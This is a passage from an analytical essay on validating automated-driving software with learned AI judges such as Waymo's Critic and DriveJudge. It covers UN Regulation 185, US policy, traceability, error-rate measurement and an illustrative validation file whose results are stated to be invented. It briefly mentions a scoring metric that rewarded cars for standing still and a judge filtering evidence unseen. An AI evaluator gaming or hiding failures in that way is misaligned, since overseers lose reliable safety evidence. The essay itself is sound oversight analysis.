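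Learned judges could also affect what companies report after approval. Manufacturers must report certain safety-related events each year, and should tell the authority about "any pre-processing of data". If a judge decides which events reach the report, that is arguably pre-processing. If the judge starts missing more events, an authority that doesn't know about it could mistake the drop in reported events for an improvement in safety.

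### The new UN rules and US policy

The UN has two new texts on automated driving, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that regulators developed them in parallel to keep their technical requirements consistent. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the UN Regulation, number 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object.

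Both texts give manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they demonstrate safety. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. UN News reports that independent auditors check the safety management and that virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. A June 2026 proposal would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

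The rules on coverage could lead a manufacturer to use a learned judge. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a passage that allows coverage to include the "behavioural competencies" a system has demonstrated, as well as the scenarios in its tests. Someone has to decide whether a car that slowed for a cyclist demonstrated the right competency, and a manufacturer might use a judge to make that decision thousands of times. Assessors must check whether the test evidence is suitable "in terms of coverage, consistency, and relevance". They could reasonably ask for the judge's error rates as part of that check, although none of the quoted passages mentions learned judges.

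The regulation doesn't appear to set a pass mark for the judge either. London notes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global text set no accuracy threshold for simulation and instead required quality in proportion to the risk. London works for the simulation company rFpro, and Foretellix sells testing software, so both benefit from strict readings of the rules. If authorities treat judges the same way, each manufacturer will have to propose an acceptable miss rate and defend it.

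UN working groups are preparing guidance to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the new rules, and plan to submit a reference document on AI in June 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they have yet to resolve questions about credibility levels, uncertainty and safety margins in virtual testing. A learned judge would raise the same questions.

The United States has made no comparable commitment. In January 2026, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, requested public comments on the draft global text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). As a party to the 1998 agreement, the country is expected either to start a process to adopt all or part of the text or to explain why it can't. The request covers test systems and safety cases but doesn't mention learned evaluators. NHTSA was also pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of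 the year, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). For now, US companies have considerable freedom in how they validate their own judges.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than about the accuracy of its Critic. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes setting performance criteria before a new software version or an expansion, and delaying the launch if the system doesn't meet them. In the test described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo runs a candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts. It measures collisions and serious injuries, which are much easier to define than reasonable driving, and compares the total with its acceptance criteria.

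In June 2025, Waymo announced that it uses twelve criteria for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria together cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place and use, and controls known risks, and whether monitoring can catch new ones. Waymo combines several methods because "no single metric or methodology" can establish safety. A steering committee and a safety board take part in the deployment decision.

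The announcement doesn't mention the Critic. Its verdicts would fit most naturally in the evidence on driving performance and in the monitoring after release. The Critic can also influence a release without appearing in the safety case. If engineers use it to choose which drives to investigate, the committee may not hear about the problems it misses. A reviewer should therefore ask where a judge has filtered the evidence, as well as where the safety case cites its scores.

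### Scale, context and traceability

Developers who favour learned judges stress scale, as Waymo does for its Critic, or context, as Sun and colleagues do for DriveJudge.

Safety engineers care more about whether someone outside the company can check the result. For example, Koopman could challenge Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash because the company had explained its model's assumptions. London values a traceable record linking the simulation to the safety claim, because investigators could use it after a crash to find where an error arose.

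Many developers want both. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "just pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. His argument was about driving software, but it also applies to a judge that takes in a scene and outputs a verdict with no intermediate steps to inspect.

Much of the disagreement depends on what traceability means. If it means that a reviewer can follow the reasons for each verdict, a fixed rule can meet the requirement but current learned judges probably can't, because their written explanations may be justifications produced after the fact. If it means saved inputs, repeatable verdicts and measured error rates, a learned judge can meet it too. The EU takes this second approach to simulators.

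Measured error rates are a better test of a judge than traceability. Bench2Drive's comfort score was fully traceable, yet it rewarded cars for standing still until someone compared the scores with what the cars had done. But measuring error rates helps only if people outside the development team supply some of the labels and choose some of the clips. If they don't, safety engineers are right to prefer rules they can read.

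### Fixed checks for collisions and law, a judge for the rest

One compromise is to use fixed checks for collisions and traffic law and a learned judge for everything else. This would prevent a judge like DriveJudge from switching off the collision rule. There is also some evidence that the combination works. Chen and colleagues trained a planner with rules plus a model's extra checks, and it did slightly better than one trained with rules alone.

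Legal checks can't be fully separated from the learned judge's assessment, because many traffic rules depend on context. A car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or edge past a red light to let an ambulance through. A fixed check that always takes precedence would mark such good driving as a failure, but allowing the judge to override it would mean relying on the judge for legal decisions too.

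Even a check with a numerical limit can need judgement. In one EU test, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Code can measure the braking precisely, but someone has to decide whether the branch was small enough to drive over safely. Engineers on a test track know because they put it there, but on a public road a model would have to classify it.

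Fixed checks also miss whatever the perception system misses, such as a school bus's stop arm. Some dangerous driving, such as driving at the speed limit past double-parked cars outside a school, breaks no precise rule. These cases would depend entirely on the judge, and they include some of the most serious ones.

A stricter version would let the judge add flags but never remove them, so that only a person could excuse a failed legal check. If 1 clip in 200 contains a justified violation, people would have to review 500 clips in a release test of 100,000, which would take less than three hours. A fleet like Waymo's, with about 36 million clips a week, would produce 180,000 to review each week. That is 1,000 hours of video, or full-time work for 25 people. The stricter version therefore adds little work to a release test, but an operator might want a judge to decide which fleet clips people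 see first.

### A validation file for one judge

EU manufacturers must write a "simulation handbook" for their virtual test tools and keep it up to date for as long as they use the tools. A judge could have a similar file. The example below is for an imaginary judge that works like DriveJudge and supplies the evidence in the safety case above, and all the results in it are invented.

| Entry | Contents |
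|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag unreasonable driving for human review in release tests in one city. The judge may not excuse a failed collision or legal check, and nobody may train the planner on its scores. |
| Labelled set | 120 failures from 120 separate drives by the current software, plus 2,000 acceptable clips. Engineers found the failures through safety-driver interventions, complaints, hard braking and random viewing. Three raters labelled each clip, and none had labelled the judge's training data. |
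| Error bounds | The judge missed 5 of the 120 failures, so its miss rate is below 9% with 95% confidence. It flagged 20 of the 2,000 acceptable clips, which puts its false-alarm rate below 1.5%. |
| Stability | Repeating the test changed no verdicts, and listing the rules in a different order changed 12 of 2,120. When engineers removed the obstacle that had justified leaving the lane, the judge withdrew its approval in 46 of 50 scenes. |
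| Independence | The judge and the planner come from different base models. An outside assessor chose 40 of the 120 failures and kept them from the developers until the test. |
| Monitoring | Staff run the judge on every failure that someone finds without it, and record the misses. |
| Withdrawal | The operator stops using the judge if it misses 6 of 30 such failures, or a single collision with a person. It also needs a new test after any change to the judge, the cameras or the planner. |

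The 120 failures would be the hardest part to obtain. At 1 failure in 3,000 clips, finding them by random viewing alone would take 2,000 hours of video. The 9% limit applies fully only if the failures found in other ways are typical, so the file should state how many came from each source. An assessor can then check whether the judge does worse on the failures found by random viewing.

The published version of DriveJudge falls well short of these results, with an AUC of 78.9% on single drives. If the scores of good and bad drives followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90% of failures would also flag about 56% of acceptable drives. At that threshold, people would have to watch about 310 of the 556 hours in the release test of 100,000 clips. Under the same assumption, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch only about 12% of failures. The AUC comes from a test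 on difficult human drives, and nobody has published DriveJudge's error rates on the failures of an automated system.

The withdrawal rule balances false alerts against late ones. A judge whose miss rate was still 9% would miss 6 or more of 30 failures about 5% of the time. If its miss rate had risen to 26%, where the claim in the safety case stops holding, it would do so about 83% of the time. Collecting 30 failures could take months, so the operator should also review the record after every serious incident. If the judge is withdrawn, software it helped to approve will still be on the road, so the file should list every release that relied on it and may need to be tested again.
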